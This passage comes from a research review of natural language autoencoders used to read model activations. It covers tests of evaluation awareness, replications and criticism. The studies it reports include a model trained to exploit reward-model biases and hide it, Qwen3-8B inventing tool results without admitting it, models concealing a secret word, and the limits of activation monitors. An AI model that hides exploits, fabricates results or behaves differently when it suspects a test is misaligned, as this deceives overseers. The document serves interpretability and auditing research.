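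The edited description contained the word "mouse", so steering may simply have promoted that word. A second experiment avoids this problem by using an edit that does not name an answer. The system prompt included a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed the reward for even numbers in the descriptions to a penalty. Steering with this edit produced odd numbers more often than steering in a random direction did. However, small changes to the prompt altered how often the model chose even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the behavior through Anthropic's public API.

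Both experiments show that the reconstructor can turn an edited description into an activation that changes behavior as expected. They are less direct evidence that the original description was accurate, because the reconstructor might produce an equally effective "mouse" direction from a description that had wrongly mentioned a rabbit. Making the same edit to a description of an unrelated activation would test this.

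### Testing claims about what the model thinks

All the accuracy rates above concern claims about the input text, which anyone can check against the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues stress that these rates do not apply to claims about the model's thinking, such as a claim that it suspects a test. These claims make the tool valuable, but there is nothing to check them against. Researchers can still apply the dependence test by changing the situation in ways that should make the model more or less likely to suspect a test.

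The researchers did this with Opus 4.6 in three ways. For each conversation, they took descriptions at 50 random tokens of the response and counted the conversation as "aware" if any description referred to an evaluation.

| Change | Expected effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real tests instead of ordinary use | More awareness | Above 5% on 10 of 16 tests, against 4% for ordinary coding sessions |
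| Steering toward or away from "this is a test" | More or less awareness | Moved as expected on all six tests |
| Rewriting prompts to be more realistic | Less awareness | Equal or lower on all 11 tests, some within noise |

On seven of the ten tests above 5%, the model never mentioned an evaluation in its own output. The 4% for coding sessions comes from two of 50 conversations, both about designing evaluations.

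The first and third changes alter the text, so a verbalizer that only recognized test-like wording would produce the same results. Steering keeps the prompt the same but adds a direction that represents being tested, and the verbalizer may just be describing that direction, as in concept injection. Together, the three changes provide good evidence that the descriptions follow something in the activation related to testing, but they don't show whether it affects what the model does.

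The percentages also don't measure how strongly the model believes it is in a test. A conversation counts as showing awareness if any of its 50 descriptions qualifies, which makes the result very sensitive to rare errors. If each description had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of ordinary conversations would be counted. The method can also miss awareness. In a scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail, Opus 4.6 more often wrote that it suspected a test than the descriptions indicated, probably because few of the 50 tokens fell near the relevant words. The researchers therefore recommend using the measure only for comparisons.

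Researchers can also check the descriptions by auditing a model with a known secret. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional Oxford study of biases in reward models, then taught it to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. AI agents equipped with the autoencoder could find the root cause of this behavior without access to the training data, and some descriptions named the Oxford study. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the same model, so it may have recalled the study from its own weights, a possibility Li and colleagues warn about. The description helps an auditor either way, but to attribute the mention of the study to a particular activation, researchers would need a verbalizer that had never learned about the study.

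### Replications and criticism since May 2026

Independent tests on smaller models found more invented claims than Anthropic had. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. Of the claims in their descriptions, 76% to 93% were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. The descriptions were still informative, because a language model that saw only a description picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 97% of the time. One description changed the name of a performer, Di'Jonn Grizzell, to "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The last two seem to preserve fragments of the surname.

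Some of these claims may be true. The judge had only the text before the activation, so it could have marked a correct expectation about what comes next as unsupported.

Lek and colleagues also retrained autoencoders for three open models. An index combining unsupported claims and writing defects rose with the FVE, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. Zhang and Turner found a similar trend with Qwen2.5-7B, as accurate claims fell from 21% at the start of reinforcement learning to 7.6% at the end. Anthropic's argument that training does not directly reward invention relied on a flat rate of invented claims, so it is weaker for these models. The difference from Anthropic's result could come from model size, training data or the judges.

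Zhang and Turner's main experiment replaced the initial summaries with deliberately false ones.

| Initial summaries | Final FVE | Accurate claims at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders rebuilt activations almost equally well, although one made about a tenth as many accurate claims. This may be partly because even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the passage about the last token contributes most to reconstruction. An autoencoder that started with only that passage of each summary reached an FVE of 0.67. In another experiment, Zhang and Turner added a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage to every initial summary, and training removed it within 100 of 780 steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it could not help the reconstructor. Training can remove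 useless text like this and still keep false text that varies with the activation.

Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score can guarantee a truthful description. Suppose the verbalizer swaps the words "mouse" and "rabbit", and the reconstructor swaps them back before rebuilding the activation. Every reconstruction is unchanged, but a human reader gets the wrong animal. The proof does not show that training produces such codes. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the related conceptual objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly explaining what the activation does.

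Denamganaï tested this difference with the released autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B. A language model read a description and tried to pick the one true account of a conversation from a list. When the false accounts described other conversations, it did well, with an AUROC of 0.86 for Qwen. When they were copies of the true account with one or two claims changed, the AUROC fell to 0.615. The same reader scored 0.563 with a description of the wrong conversation, so the right description closed only 12% of the gap to a perfect score:

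(0.615 − 0.563) / (1 − 0.563) = 0.12

The figure was about 25% for Gemma and nearly 100% for a reader with the full conversation. An activation oracle for Gemma reached 19%, though Denamganaï gave it only a general request to describe the text.

Denamganaï also tested a claim about the model's processing rather than the text, which was whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Asking the question again without the hint showed whether it had. A linear probe could find this information in the activation, but readers of the activation's descriptions recovered little of it.

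*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), a study connected with Anthropic, reports a similar hint test on Qwen3-8B. Neither longer training nor changes to the method improved the results. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probe is evidence against this explanation for the two models it covered. It supports another explanation, which Bazzani and Mossing raise for other tasks, that the information is present but describing it does not help reconstruction.

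Other results are more favorable. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess the age or native language of a text's author, or the period in which a book was written. It was nearly always more accurate with the autoencoder's descriptions than with the text, a kind of baseline that older verbalizers could not beat. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so a stronger model could find the clues there. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) took models trained to conceal a secret word, verbalized the difference between each model's activations and those of the original model, and recovered the word in most cases. This is a clear test because the secret word is known and is a fact about the modified model, not the input.

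Researchers have also tried to reduce invented claims. Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accurate claims and penalized false ones. When they did this throughout training, false claims became rarer mainly because the descriptions became vague, with phrases such as "likely university setting". Doing it only for the last 50 steps improved accuracy with little added vagueness, although the autoencoder became less sensitive to injected concepts. Lek and colleagues instead changed the reconstruction task so that the description has to help restore the activation from noisy copies. This lowered the share of unsupported claims from 78–84% to 61–73%.

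One of Bazzani and Mossing's tests applies a verbalizer to confabulation. They gave Qwen3-8B office tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the tasks where it reliably invented a result without admitting it. They then verbalized activations from the invented passage. Some descriptions referred to "mock license records" or fake audit results, and the judge wrongly flagged only about 1% of transcripts that contained no invention. Results varied too much between training runs to compare methods. The tool failure is part of the conversation, so a verbalizer could infer from it that the result was fake, even if Qwen did not represent it as fake. Comparing invented and genuine results after the same tool failure would help separate these explanations.
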